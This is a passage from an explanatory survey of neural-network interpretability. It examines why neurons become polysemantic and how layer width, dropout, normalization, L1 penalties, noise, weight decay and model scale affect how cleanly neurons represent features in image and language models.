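Together, the first and third parts concentrate the feature in one neuron. The first makes each weight grow in proportion to its size, while the penalty shrinks every weight by the same amount. Suppose weights grow by 10% per step and the penalty subtracts 0.04. A weight of 0.5 gains 0.05 and loses 0.04, so it grows, while a weight of 0.3 gains only 0.03, so it shrinks. Growth slows as the feature approaches full strength, so larger weights begin to shrink too. Eventually only one is left, usually the one that was largest at the start.

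We can estimate how often two features end up with the same winner. This is the birthday problem, with neurons in place of days and features in place of people. Any two features have a $1/m$ chance of sharing a winner, and there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of features, so the expected number of colliding pairs is

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2m}$$

With 100 features and 1,000 neurons, the expected number of feature pairs sharing a neuron is 4,950/1,000, or about five, even though there are ten times as many neurons as features. Bringing the expected number down to one takes about 5,000 neurons, and even then there is a 63% chance that at least one pair shares a neuron.

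Only about half of these collisions produce a polysemantic neuron, because weights can be positive or negative. If both features have weights of the same sign on the neuron, they interfere, and training removes at least one of them from it. If the signs are opposite, $W_i \cdot W_j$ is negative and the ReLU sets it to zero. The overlap then doesn't increase the loss, so both features stay.

The expected number of polysemantic neurons is therefore about $n^2/4m$. In the example, this is 2.5 rather than five, and about 2,500 neurons are enough to bring it down to one. The researchers trained networks with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons, and the formula was fairly accurate. For those networks it predicts:

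| Neurons | Neurons with two features | Neurons with one feature | Unused neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 64 | 128 | 64 |
| 1,024 | 16 | 224 | 784 |
| 4,096 | 4 | 248 | 3,844 |

As the layer widens, the monosemantic share of the neurons in use rises from 67% to 98%, so almost all the mixing disappears. The monosemantic share of all neurons falls from 50% to 6%, but only because most neurons in the wider layer are unused. Unused neurons could also explain the falling share in the widest networks that Jermyn and colleagues trained.

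According to the post, a layer needs only as many neurons as features to avoid a shortage, but roughly the square of that number to avoid accidental sharing. The larger number is needed only to remove every collision. With ten neurons per feature, only about 5% of features share a neuron, which would be good enough for many purposes.

*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves, under a similar requirement, that a method of training sparse autoencoders (networks that do the kind of dictionary learning described earlier) recovers the right features. The proof assumes the autoencoder has at least $n^2$ neurons, so that each feature almost certainly starts with a neuron of its own. Training might also succeed with far fewer neurons.

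It's unclear how much accidental sharing happens in ordinary networks. In the small model, the neurons have no nonlinearity of their own, so a neuron can represent one feature with positive values and another with negative values. A ReLU neuron can't do this, because it outputs zero instead of a negative number. The polysemantic neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cats and cars fires positively for both, so this mechanism can't explain it. The post suggests features could also share a neuron harmlessly if they never occur in the same context and the network can use the context to tell them apart.

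The training data is another weakness, because no input contains two features. A commenter under the post predicted that if features often occurred together, polysemanticity would fall a lot, perhaps to zero. One of the researchers replied that most unrelated features rarely occur together in practice, but agreed that someone should test the prediction. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that noise, like an L1 penalty, can preserve accidental sharing, and that Lecomte and colleagues also observed the effect in trained models.

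### Wider image networks

Bau and colleagues widened the last convolutional layer of AlexNet from 256 units to 768 and trained the network to recognize scenes. Its accuracy was half a percentage point lower than the standard network's, but the layer had many more units that matched a labelled concept, and it detected many more distinct concepts. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 and then 2,048 units, didn't significantly increase the number of distinct concepts.

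In the longer version of the study, Zhou and colleagues also tripled the width of the second, third and fourth convolutional layers. The wider network had more distinct detectors throughout its convolutional layers, and its accuracy was about half a point higher than the standard network's.

If the number of concepts stays about the same while the layer grows from 768 units to 2,048, the number of concepts per unit falls by more than 60%. The share of clean units need not fall, because several units can detect the same concept. For example, 20 clean dog detectors would count as one concept.

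Bau and colleagues suggest that AlexNet may be unable to separate any more concepts, or that recognizing scenes may not require any more. The method may also have too few labels, since its list leaves out concepts such as "the corner of a room", an example from Zhou and colleagues. They also warn that counting distinct detectors might favour large networks.

In the wide networks, the researchers also removed the fully connected layers that follow the convolutional ones in the standard network. Instead, they averaged each channel over the image and passed the averages to the final classifier. Some of the extra detectors might be due to this change.

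*Frivolous Units* (Casper, Boix and colleagues, 2019) examines what the additional units in wide networks do. The researchers trained several kinds of image network at widths from a quarter to four times the usual size, and counted two kinds of dispensable unit. Prunable units are ones you can remove without changing the output much. Redundant units are ones whose activations you can calculate as a weighted sum of the activations of other units in the layer.

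In almost every experiment, doubling the width more than doubled the number of prunable units and the number of redundant units. The number of other units also rose, but less than twofold. For example, if a layer went from 40 redundant units out of 100 to 100 out of 200, the number of non-redundant units would rise from 60 to 100, but their share would fall from 60% to 50%. The pattern held with and without explicit regularization, although weight initialization affected whether the networks developed more prunable units or more redundant ones.

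We can't tell from the growth in redundant units whether wide layers are cleaner, because a redundant unit can be clean or polysemantic. If a layer already has a dog detector and a car detector, a second copy of the dog detector is redundant and clean, while a unit that adds the activations of the two detectors is redundant and polysemantic.

This redundancy seems to count against the idea that these layers are short of neurons, since a layer without enough neurons wouldn't be expected to contain duplicates. But Casper and colleagues measured redundancy by counting the dimensions needed to explain 95% of the variance in a layer's activations. A feature that appears in one image out of 10,000 adds almost nothing to that variance. A layer could therefore look highly redundant by this measure even if the remaining 5% includes more rare features than the layer has room for.

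The researchers also checked whether units in wide networks were harder to interpret. They generated images that strongly activate individual units and measured how much neighbouring pixels differed, on the assumption that smoother images are easier to interpret. They compared ResNet-18 at a quarter and at four times its usual width, and Inception-v3 at a quarter of its usual width and at its usual width. Thin and wide networks differed, but neither produced consistently smoother images across layers. Smoothness is a poor guide to polysemanticity, because an image that combines a cat and a car can be just as smooth as one of a cat alone.

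### Telling a shortage from an accident

In a toy model, changing only the width can help distinguish the two causes. If the set of features is fixed and features share neurons by accident, doubling the number of neurons halves the number of polysemantic ones. If neurons are scarce and the network doesn't yet represent some features, doubling the width can increase the number of polysemantic neurons. In the earlier example with 5,000 features, increasing the dimensions from 1,000 to 2,000 raised the number of shared dimensions from 500 to 1,000.

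This test works less well in real networks, because wider ones may represent more features. If the number of features grows in proportion to the number of neurons, so does $n^2/4m$, and accidental sharing would affect a constant fraction of the layer. A shortage of neurons could produce the same pattern.

Counting features would help more. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that to show a layer represents more features than it has neurons, researchers would need to recover more features than neurons from its activations, using a specified method. This would prove that some features have to share neurons, but not that any particular neuron is polysemantic for this reason, since the layer could also contain accidental collisions.

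A more direct test is to look for a cleaner network with the same width, training data and loss. If one exists, a shortage of neurons didn't force the original network to be polysemantic. Jermyn and colleagues found such networks for their toy task. Lecomte and colleagues call for research on how much performance real networks would lose by becoming less polysemantic. A failed search would be weaker evidence, because a cleaner network might exist but be hard to find by training.

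*Incidental polysemanticity* proposes an experiment on a single neuron that represents two features:

1. Make a copy of the neuron, and halve the outgoing weights of both copies so that the network's output doesn't change.
2. Add a little noise to each copy's incoming weights.
3. Train the network a bit longer, and see whether each copy takes over one of the features.

The post suggests copying a neuron as a possible cure for accidental sharing. This is a flawed test of why features share a neuron, because the copy gives the network an extra neuron, and the features might then separate even if a shortage of neurons had caused the sharing. A fairer test would remove a different neuron at the same time and check that the loss doesn't rise after retraining.

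Knowing which features share neurons would also help explain why they share. According to the capacity theory, the most important features should have their own dimensions and less important ones should share. In the model of accidental sharing, every feature is equally important and equally likely to share a neuron with another. If important features in a real network shared neurons about as often as unimportant ones, it would be hard to attribute the sharing to a shortage of dimensions.

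## Do dropout, normalization and other regularization change polysemanticity?

Regularization can change polysemanticity, but the effect depends on the method and on where in the network it acts. Regularization methods change training to help a network perform well on new data, for example by adding noise or penalizing large weights. In experiments on image networks, batch normalization made neurons less likely to match a recognizable concept, and so did dropout when it acted directly on the layer under study. An L1 penalty on activations seems to make neurons less polysemantic.

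Most of the evidence comes from toy models and image networks. There is much less on language models, where the effects could be different.

### Why dropout could push either way

At each training step, dropout sets each neuron in a layer to zero with a fixed probability. At a dropout rate of 20%, a feature stored in a single neuron is lost 20% of the time, while a feature spread over four neurons is lost completely only 0.16% of the time. Dropout therefore favours spreading features over several neurons, which tends to make neurons polysemantic.

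But features that are spread across several neurons can interfere when dropout removes some of them. Suppose a network represents "dog" by setting two neurons to (1, 1) and "car" by setting them to (1, −1). These directions are perpendicular, so later layers can distinguish them. If dropout removes the second neuron, both become (1, 0), and later layers can no longer do so. If each feature had its own neuron, dropout could erase a feature but couldn't make it look like the other one.

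A network can also gain redundancy without mixing features by keeping several copies of each single-feature neuron, but this leaves room for fewer features. With three copies of each, a layer of 900 neurons has room for only 300 features.

Morcos and colleagues argued in 2018 that dropout encourages a network to make only as many copies of information as it needs to survive the dropout rate used in training. They tested this on small networks that classify handwritten digits, using dropout rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. Some networks were trained on correct labels and others on random labels, which they had to memorize. Removing neurons barely affected training accuracy until the share removed exceeded the dropout rate. Beyond that point, accuracy fell much faster in the memorizing networks. The networks trained on correct labels were about equally robust at all three rates, so a higher rate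 didn't give them noticeably more redundancy. The experiment can't show whether the redundancy came from clean copies or from mixed neurons.

Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, argue that dropout favours mixing. They treat a network as a noisy communication channel. Let $C$ be the amount of information a layer could carry without dropout, $D$ the dropout rate and $N$ the number of layers with dropout. Without redundancy, each layer loses a fraction $D$ of what is left, so the amount that gets through is roughly

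$$C(1-D)^N$$

With enough redundancy to correct the errors, it is roughly $C(1-D)$, regardless of the number of layers. For ten layers and a dropout rate of 20%, that is 80% of $C$ instead of 11%.

Marshall and Kirchner conclude that networks trained with dropout should distribute information over many neurons, which discourages monosemantic ones. However, their comparison assumes that a monosemantic code has only one neuron per feature. A code with several monosemantic neurons per feature would also survive dropout, though it would use the available neurons less efficiently.

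They also varied the dropout rate in an image autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. Higher rates generally concentrated the variance of the activations in fewer directions, which suggests more redundancy. But rotating the activations would leave those variances unchanged, so they can't be used to determine whether features line up with neurons.

### Less superposition in toy models

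In *Superposition and Dropout*, Pona (2023) added dropout to Elhage and colleagues' toy model with five features in two dimensions. Even when features were very sparse, the network never learned the pentagon arrangement that stores all five. It stored at most four, in pairs pointing in opposite directions, and the features lined up with the two coordinate axes. Dropout also reduced superposition in a larger model, with 20 features in five dimensions, when features were very sparse.

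Dropout made the networks perform worse, but poor performance can't explain why they had less superposition. Pona stopped training a network without dropout once it performed equally badly, and it still had much more superposition than the networks with dropout.

Pona's tentative explanation is that, for a feature spread over $n$ neurons, the chance that dropout removes none of them is $(1-p)^n$, where $p$ is the dropout rate. At the main experiment's rate of 40%, that chance is 60% for one neuron but only 13% for four. However, the formula treats any loss as equally damaging, so it leaves out the benefit of spreading a feature, which is that losing one neuron out of four is less serious than losing the only one.

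The exception was when features were common and differed in importance. In that case, dropout slightly increased superposition because the network tended to represent the less important features weakly instead of leaving them out.

*Dropout can create a privileged basis in the ReLU output model*, another LessWrong post, examines how dropout affects the alignment of features with the coordinate axes. It describes an experiment that trained many toy networks on equally important features, each present 20% of the time, and recorded the direction of the longest feature vector in each network. Without dropout, every direction was equally common. Low dropout rates made the features avoid the axes, while rates above about 50% made them line up with the axes. The effect was weak or absent when features were common. A low dropout rate could therefore make individual neurons more polysemantic, even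 if a high rate makes them less so.

The hidden coordinates in both toy models have no nonlinearity, so only dropout distinguishes them from other directions. MLP neurons already have a nonlinearity that does this, so dropout might affect their alignment less. Pona also expects the effect to be more complicated in transformers with many layers.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, measured superposition without knowing the features in advance. They trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer's activations and calculated each learned feature's share $p_i$ of the total activation. The number of "effective features" is then

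$$F = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

The researchers weight features by their share of the activation, so four features with equal shares count as four, but if one has 97% and the others have 1% each, they count as about 1.2. They define superposition as this effective count, $F$, divided by the number of neurons, and found that dropout systematically reduced it. They suggest that dropout acts like a limit on the network's capacity, which makes sense if redundancy uses some of that capacity.

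Dropout can reduce superposition and increase polysemanticity at the same time, so this doesn't necessarily contradict Marshall and Kirchner, though it seems to. Suppose a layer of 100 neurons represents 200 features, each spread over two neurons, so the average neuron responds to four features. With dropout, the layer might represent only 50 features but spread each over ten neurons. It would then have fewer features than neurons, and therefore no superposition, but the average neuron would respond to five features instead of four.

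### Where dropout acts in an image network

In image networks, dropout seems to affect the layer it disrupts differently from the layer before it. In 2017, Bau and colleagues tested a version of AlexNet that had dropout only in the fully connected layers, which come after the convolutional ones. When they trained it without dropout, the last convolutional layer, conv5, had more texture detectors but fewer object detectors, and accuracy fell from 50.0% to 49.2%.

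Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, instead added dropout to conv5 itself, randomly removing half its channels in each training batch. Far fewer conv5 units matched a labelled concept, and accuracy was 2% lower.

They also removed each unit of the trained networks in turn and recorded which image class was most affected. With dropout on conv5, removing a single conv5 unit did much less damage to its most affected class, apparently because dropout had spread the information about each class over many units. In conv4, the layer before, removing a unit did more damage than it did without dropout, so information had become more concentrated there.

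The results of the two experiments are consistent if dropout spreads information out in the layer where it acts but encourages specialization in the layer just before, which is conv5 in the standard AlexNet. This is a guess based on one kind of network, and neither study was designed to test it.

The conv5 result is some of the better evidence that dropout can make neurons less interpretable, because both networks had the same number of units in that layer and the researchers tested them with the same labels. But it doesn't directly measure polysemanticity, since a unit that responds to a single concept may match no label if that concept isn't on the list.

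The effect may not extend to other networks. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) introduces an automated way to analyse neurons in image networks and reports that dropout made little difference in ResNet-34 and ResNet-50.

### Batch normalization

During training, batch normalization subtracts each channel's average over the current batch of images, divides by the standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. Its main purpose is to make training faster and more stable.

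When Bau and colleagues added batch normalization to every convolutional layer of AlexNet, accuracy rose from 50.0% to 50.5%, but the number of concept detectors fell significantly. Chance differences between training runs probably don't explain the drop, because three repeats of the original network, trained from different random starting points, had similar numbers of detectors.

They propose that batch normalization makes it easier for training to rotate a layer's activations. Suppose two uncorrelated channels have variances of 100 and 1. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives both a variance of 50.5. If normalization has already given both channels a variance of 1, the same rotation leaves both variances at 1. Training might therefore move more easily towards a rotated solution, and Bau and colleagues had already found that random rotations destroy most concept detectors.

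This is only an intuition, and AlexNet's ReLU weakens it. The ReLU still acts on each channel separately, so a rotation changes what the layer computes even if it doesn't change the variances.

Batch normalization may also make rarely firing neurons less common. If a channel's inputs to the ReLU are normally distributed around zero, the channel fires half the time. The learned shift can lower that rate, but the shift usually starts at zero. In Jermyn and colleagues' toy networks, negative starting biases made neurons more monosemantic. Batch normalization might make them more polysemantic, although Jermyn and colleagues didn't test this.

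Morcos and colleagues compared convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 with and without batch normalization. Many channels in the networks without it had high class selectivity. Selectivity was substantially lower with batch normalization, but each channel carried more information about the class overall. They conclude that batch normalization encourages channels that carry information about several classes. The networks with batch normalization were also more robust to the removal of channels, as you'd expect if the information was more spread out.

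Lower selectivity could mean that channels mix unrelated features, or that they detect general features shared by many classes. The loss of concept detectors in AlexNet points more towards mixing, because Network Dissection also counts detectors of general features, such as textures and colours, if they are on its list of concepts.

Transformers generally use layer normalization, which rescales the vector for each token instead of standardizing each neuron over a batch. These results therefore don't show how normalization affects neurons in language models.

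### L1 penalties

An L1 penalty adds the absolute values of a network's weights or activations to its loss. This encourages features to align with single neurons, because spreading a feature over several neurons increases the penalty. A feature that activates one neuron at strength 1 has a penalty of 1. If the network spreads a vector of the same length evenly over four neurons, each has a strength of 1/2 and the penalty is 2. Over $n$ neurons, the penalty is $\sqrt{n}$.

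An L1 penalty doesn't necessarily prevent two features from sharing a neuron. If dogs and cars never appear in the same image, the penalty is no larger when one neuron represents both than when each has its own. In the small model of accidental sharing described earlier, an L1 penalty on the weights caused features that landed on the same neuron to stay there.

The best evidence that L1 penalties help comes from SemanticLens. It takes the images that most activate a neuron, converts them to vectors with a model such as CLIP, and sorts them into two groups. It then adds up the vectors in each group and calculates

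$$\text{polysemanticity} = 1 - \cos(v_1, v_2)$$

where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the two sums. A neuron whose groups both contain dogs scores close to 0, while one with a group of dogs and a group of cars scores higher. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* reports that an L1 penalty on activations made neurons in image networks less polysemantic.

This tests for polysemanticity more directly than counting concept detectors does, since it compares the different things a neuron responds to. But like many other measures, it ignores weak activations.

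### Noise and adversarial training

Adding noise to the training data can have similar effects to an L1 penalty. In *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) trained networks to reconstruct CIFAR-10 images from copies with Gaussian noise added. Even without an L1 penalty, most neurons were inactive most of the time. The neurons specialized in features that explain much of the variation in the images, and the patterns they detected resembled those that biological neurons respond to. Bricken and colleagues show mathematically that training with noise is like adding three terms to the loss.

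Roughly, noise favours inactive neurons because a ReLU neuron passes noise on only when its input is above zero. If the input is zero when the neuron's feature is absent, noise activates the neuron half the time. If the input is instead three standard deviations below zero, noise activates it about 0.1% of the time. Noise therefore favours a low resting input, which acts much like a negative bias.

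Neurons that rarely fire aren't always monosemantic. A neuron could fire on ten unrelated patterns that each occur in one image out of 10,000 and still be inactive 99.9% of the time. If neurons specialize in high-variance features, rare features might also be left without neurons of their own.

Adversarial training exposes a network to small input changes chosen to cause mistakes. Bereska and colleagues found that its effect on superposition depended on the task and the size of the network, although they had expected it to reduce superposition because attackers might exploit overlapping features. Adversarial training increased the number of effective features on simple tasks with plenty of capacity, but reduced it on harder tasks or in smaller networks. This held for several kinds of network, including ResNet-18, and for three datasets of small images. A regularizer that reduces superposition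 in a narrow network may therefore increase it in a wide one.

### Weight decay

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, which is roughly the same as penalizing the sum of the squared weights. Unlike an L1 penalty, it does not depend on how many neurons a feature is spread across. The vectors (1, 0, 0, 0) and (1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2) have the same sum of squares, so weight decay alone does not push a network to align features with neurons.

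Weight decay can affect how many features a network represents, since every extra feature needs some weights. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) studied this in a toy model with $n$ features and $m$ dimensions, where $n$ is much larger than $m$. The researchers counted a feature as represented if its vector was longer than 1/2. The model represented nearly all $n$ features when weight decay was weak, but only about $m$ when it was strong. With 1,000 features and 50 dimensions, that would be a drop from nearly 1,000 represented features to about 50. The result held when the researchers varied how steeply frequency fell from the most common features to the rarest.

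If weight decay reduces the number of features in an MLP layer, the average neuron may have fewer to represent, but the remaining features could still be spread over many neurons. The toy model can't show whether this happens because it leaves out the transformer layers, including their MLP neurons. Its features imitate some properties of language, such as sparsity and unequal importance, but it doesn't test weight decay in a language model.

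### Training selectivity up or down

The methods so far affect neurons indirectly. In 2020, Leavitt and Morcos instead added a term to the loss that rewarded or penalized class selectivity, to test whether networks need selective units. Removing units from a trained network can't show this, because it only tests whether the network uses the selective units it happened to learn.

The effects on accuracy were:

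| Change in selectivity | Network and data | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced | ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | Rose by more than 2% |
| Reduced by a factor of 2.5 | ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | No change |
| Reduced nearly to zero | ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | Fell by about 2% |
| Increased | All networks and datasets tested | Fell significantly |

Networks evidently don't need selective units to perform well, and forcing them to have more is harmful. However, an ordinary network can still rely on a selective unit for a few classes. When Zhou, Sun and colleagues removed a unit that detects beds from a version of AlexNet that recognizes scenes, overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23% and on bedrooms by 15%. Another network might manage without a unit like this.

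Rewarding neurons for selectivity does little to separate unrelated features, so the effect of such a reward doesn't show that monosemantic neurons hurt accuracy. In a network that recognizes 200 classes, a unit that responds equally to one breed of dog and one type of car can gain only 0.01 in selectivity by dropping the car. A detector that responds cleanly to the fur of 40 kinds of animal can gain 0.33 by narrowing to one breed. The reward therefore discourages the useful fur detector much more than the polysemantic unit.

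A penalty on selectivity is just as ambiguous. A network could reduce a dog detector's selectivity by making it respond to cars as well, or by turning it into a fur detector. Both changes lower the selectivity index, but only the first makes the neuron more polysemantic. To target polysemanticity, a training method would have to distinguish groups of related inputs from groups of unrelated ones.

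Chang, Deng and Chen (2025), in *SAFR*, trained a transformer on two text classification tasks with added loss terms that encourage it to represent important tokens monosemantically but let strongly related tokens share neurons. They used a separate method to identify the important tokens and the network's attention weights to identify the related ones. They report that this made the model easier to interpret without making its predictions worse.

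This result is encouraging for text, but the method controls how tokens share neurons, and a token isn't the same as a feature. A model that sorts text into a few classes also needs to represent far fewer features than one that predicts every next token, so its neurons may be much easier to keep monosemantic.

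## Are neurons in larger models cleaner on average?

There is no good evidence that neurons in larger models are cleaner on average. In image networks, people can predict what activates a neuron about equally well in small and large models, and more accurate models score slightly lower on an automated version of the same test. Larger language models are more likely to have a single neuron that detects a programming language or a fact about a person, but GPT-4's explanations of neurons get worse as models grow.

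None of these results comes from counting the features each neuron responds to. Models of different sizes also tend to differ in their data, training or architecture, so size is rarely the only possible explanation for a difference.

### People's predictions for nine image networks

There were two reasons to expect neurons to become cleaner with scale. A network with more units has less need to put features in superposition. Networks trained on more data also make decisions more like people's, so they might rely on features that people recognize. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested whether individual units do become easier to understand with scale.

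The nine networks compared ranged in size from GoogLeNet (InceptionV1), with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were variants of others. For example, WideResNet-50 is a wider ResNet-50, and one ResNet-50 was trained on 400 million captioned images instead of about a million labelled ones.

More than 1,900 people took the psychophysics test described earlier, choosing between two new images after seeing nine that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly. The researchers picked 84 units from each model by drawing a layer at random and then a unit from that layer, and about 30 people judged each unit. About 76,000 of the 130,000 responses passed the quality checks.

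People chose correctly about 80% of the time for every model, compared with 50% for guessing. Most of the differences between models weren't statistically significant. None of the newer networks beat GoogLeNet, and two of the most modern, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer (ViT), did slightly worse. The networks' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60% to 85%, but it didn't predict how well people understood their units.

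The study could have missed a small effect. If unit scores within a model have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, an average over 84 units is uncertain by about 3 points either way. The largest network in the study also had only 13 times as many parameters as the smallest. The largest vision model at the time had 22 billion parameters, but its developers hadn't released it.

The 80% figure also overstates how easy the units are to understand, because the two new images were the ones that activated each unit most and least in all of ImageNet. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two versions of ResNet-50 with slightly less extreme images, starting at the 99th percentile of activation. Accuracy fell sharply, even though an image at that percentile still activates the unit more than almost any other image does.

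This is what we'd expect if units also respond moderately to other things. The researchers doubt that the harder images reflect a different kind of behaviour, because each unit's activations form one smooth hump rather than several peaks. But a unit that responds strongly to cats and slightly less strongly to cars could also produce a single hump if the two ranges of activations overlap. Since both networks were the same size, the experiment can't show whether the problem gets worse with scale.

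### A baseline that differs between models

Small differences between models in this kind of test may not mean much, because people can sometimes choose correctly without understanding the unit. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) repeated the task for two of the nine networks, replacing the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the unit's activation range, which give almost no information about what it detects.

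Participants should have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32. They could still see the weakly activating examples, so they could reject whichever new image resembled those.

In the original experiment, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%. When Colin and colleagues subtract each model's baseline, the ranking reverses, with ViT-B/32 about 26 points above its baseline and ResNet-50 about 23 points above its own.

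However, subtracting the baseline isn't the only reasonable correction. People could score at most 40 points above the baseline for ResNet-50 and 46 points above it for ViT-B/32. They achieved about 57% of the possible gain for both, so the two models are equally interpretable by this measure. The choice of correction therefore affects any ranking of the models more than it affects the conclusion that scale makes little difference.

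### An automated test of 835 models

In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with DreamSim, a model that estimates how similar two images look to people. This is the automated measure mentioned earlier. For a new image $q$, let $s(q, E^+)$ be its average similarity to the strongly activating examples and $s(q, E^-)$ its average similarity to the weakly activating ones. The difference is

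$$\Delta(q) = s(q, E^+) - s(q, E^-)$$

If $q^+$ is the new image that really activates the unit more and $q^-$ is the other, the estimated probability of choosing correctly is

$$p = \sigma\big(\alpha\,[\Delta(q^+) - \Delta(q^-)]\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is a function that converts any number to a probability, and $\alpha$ is a constant chosen so that the results have about the same range as human scores. A unit's score is the average of $p$ over 20 pairs of images.

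The scores had a correlation of 0.80 with people's scores for the same units, close to the maximum of about 0.82 that random variation in the human scores allows. The measure also correctly predicted units in GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 that 236 new participants would find especially easy or hard.

Across 835 models, the average score ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet came first. More accurate models tended to score lower. (The correlation is −0.50 in the paper's text and −0.54 in its figure.)

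Interpretability can fall as accuracy rises even when model size stays fixed. Zimmermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 for 100 passes through ImageNet. Its average interpretability score jumped to about 0.93 after the first pass, then declined for the rest of training while accuracy improved. They suggest that the network first learns simple features, such as colours, and later replaces them with more complex ones that people find harder to recognize. If so, more accurate models could score lower even if their units don't mix more features.

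The score may also be poor at detecting mixing. In an exploratory test, the researchers compared the scores of a layer's units with those of features that sparse autoencoders had learned from that layer, and found no systematic difference. Either the autoencoders failed to separate mixed features, or the score couldn't detect the improvement. Even an untrained ResNet-50 scored above chance, apparently because many of its units responded to colour. Similar scores for small and large models are therefore only weak evidence that they are equally polysemantic.

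### Training matters as much as size in vision transformers

Colin and colleagues also compared six vision transformers, using a new test that avoids the problem of differing baselines. They tested sparse autoencoder features rather than neurons, and took them only from the end of each network. The results therefore show how recognizable a model's features are, not how many of them share a neuron.

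In one experiment, participants saw examples of a feature, with the relevant regions highlighted, and clicked where they thought it would appear in a new image. In another, they described the feature in words, and the researchers measured how similar different people's descriptions were. All the models in the table are the same size except ViT-S, which is smaller:

| Model | Training | Location score (chance = 50) | Agreement between descriptions |
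|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Labelled images | 80.3 | 0.493 |
| ViT-B | Labelled images | 86.0 | 0.519 |
| CLIP | Images with text | 79.7 | 0.440 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 0.458 |
| SigLIP | Images with text | 71.4 | 0.443 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71.0 | 0.433 |

The larger of the two models trained on labels had a location score about 6 points higher. Scores among the five models of equal size differed by up to 15 points, so training seems to matter at least as much as size. However, a comparison of only two sizes is very limited evidence, and the autoencoder for ViT-B learned twice as many features as the one for ViT-S.

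The researchers tested the features that contributed most to classifying ImageNet images, which may have favoured the models trained on labels. They also found that features active in a small part of the image were easier to understand. This could explain why DINOv3, whose training encourages such local features, did better than DINOv2.

Colin and colleagues conclude that interpretability is unrelated to performance, but this is hard to establish with six models. One correlation was −0.77, which would be strong if real, but its p-value was 0.07.

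Still, the experiment suggests another reason to be careful with tests on neurons. A model's neurons may score low for reasons other than mixing if people find its features harder to recognize even after an autoencoder has been trained to separate them.

### Which features gain a neuron in larger language models

The most controlled comparison for language models is the Pythia study, in which Gurnee and colleagues tested over 100 features in seven models trained on the same data. For each feature, they trained probes that could use 1 to 256 neurons, and reported the result for the layer where the probe worked best. A feature is more sparsely represented if a probe needs fewer neurons to detect it.

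On average, representations became sparser as models grew, but the trend depended on the kind of feature:

- Programming languages and facts about people, such as their occupation, became easier to detect with a few neurons.
- Parts of speech and compound words barely changed.
- Some of the simplest properties of text seemed to be most sparsely represented in the smallest models.

Gurnee and colleagues propose two processes that could produce these trends. First, models may learn features roughly in order of how much they help with prediction. Recognizing verbs helps even a small model, so it learns to do so, and a larger model represents verbs in much the same way. Recognizing people's occupations helps less often, so only a larger model has enough neurons to dedicate one to it.

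The second process is neuron splitting, in which a larger model replaces one broad neuron with several more specific ones, as in the earlier example of words in capital letters.

Splitting makes a feature look less sparse even if every neuron involved is clean. Suppose a neuron in the small model fires on all-caps words and nothing else, so its F1 is 1. In the large model, one neuron detects abbreviations, which make up half of these words, and other neurons detect the rest. The abbreviation neuron has perfect precision but 50% recall, so its F1 for all-caps words is 0.67. Anyone who probes only for all-caps words will conclude that the larger model has a worse neuron, even though each of its neurons cleanly detects a narrower feature.

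If larger models needed less superposition, we might expect word pairs to move from shared neurons to dedicated ones. The compound-word test could miss this change because many polysemantic neurons already passed it almost perfectly. Its flat result therefore doesn't show whether those neurons became cleaner.

Neither process implies that the average neuron is cleaner in a larger model. A model that gains a neuron for one rare feature may also learn ten still rarer features that share neurons. Gurnee and colleagues also looked for the best neurons for each feature, which gives larger models an advantage. Their results suggest that a larger model is a better place to find a neuron that detects a programming language, but they don't show how clean a randomly chosen neuron would be.

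### Why removing one neuron matters less in a larger model

Removing a French neuron raised the loss on French text by 8% in the smallest Pythia model but by only 0.2% in the largest. The effect is 40 times smaller in a model with about 43 times as many neurons, so it shrank roughly in proportion to each neuron's share of the network. The smaller effect therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the larger model relies less on dedicated neurons.

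The larger model might have several neurons that detect French, or it might have split the feature into more specific ones. It might also be better at recognizing French from the preceding words through attention. None of these explanations requires the neuron to be polysemantic. A fairer comparison would remove the same fraction of each model's neurons, or about 43 French-related neurons from the largest model, if it has that many.

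Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, report a similar trend for neurons that respond to a word's role in a sentence. In "The dog took a long walk", for example, the dog is the agent, the one who does something. They trained four small transformers on the same Wikipedia text, found neurons associated with particular roles, and set those neurons' weights to zero. They then trained each model to answer questions such as "Who took a walk?" and compared its scores with those of an intact model:

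| Parameters, excluding embeddings | Change in score for agents | Change in score for times |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | −2.9 points | −2.4 points |
| 3.2 million | −1.9 points | −4.9 points |
| 18.9 million | +1.9 points | −2.4 points |
| 56.7 million | +14.4 points | −4.9 points |

Removing the agent neurons hurt the two smaller models but helped the two larger ones. Griffiths and Musolesi suggest that larger models represent agents in a more distributed way, and that the removed neurons had begun to interfere. The time neurons remained useful at every size.

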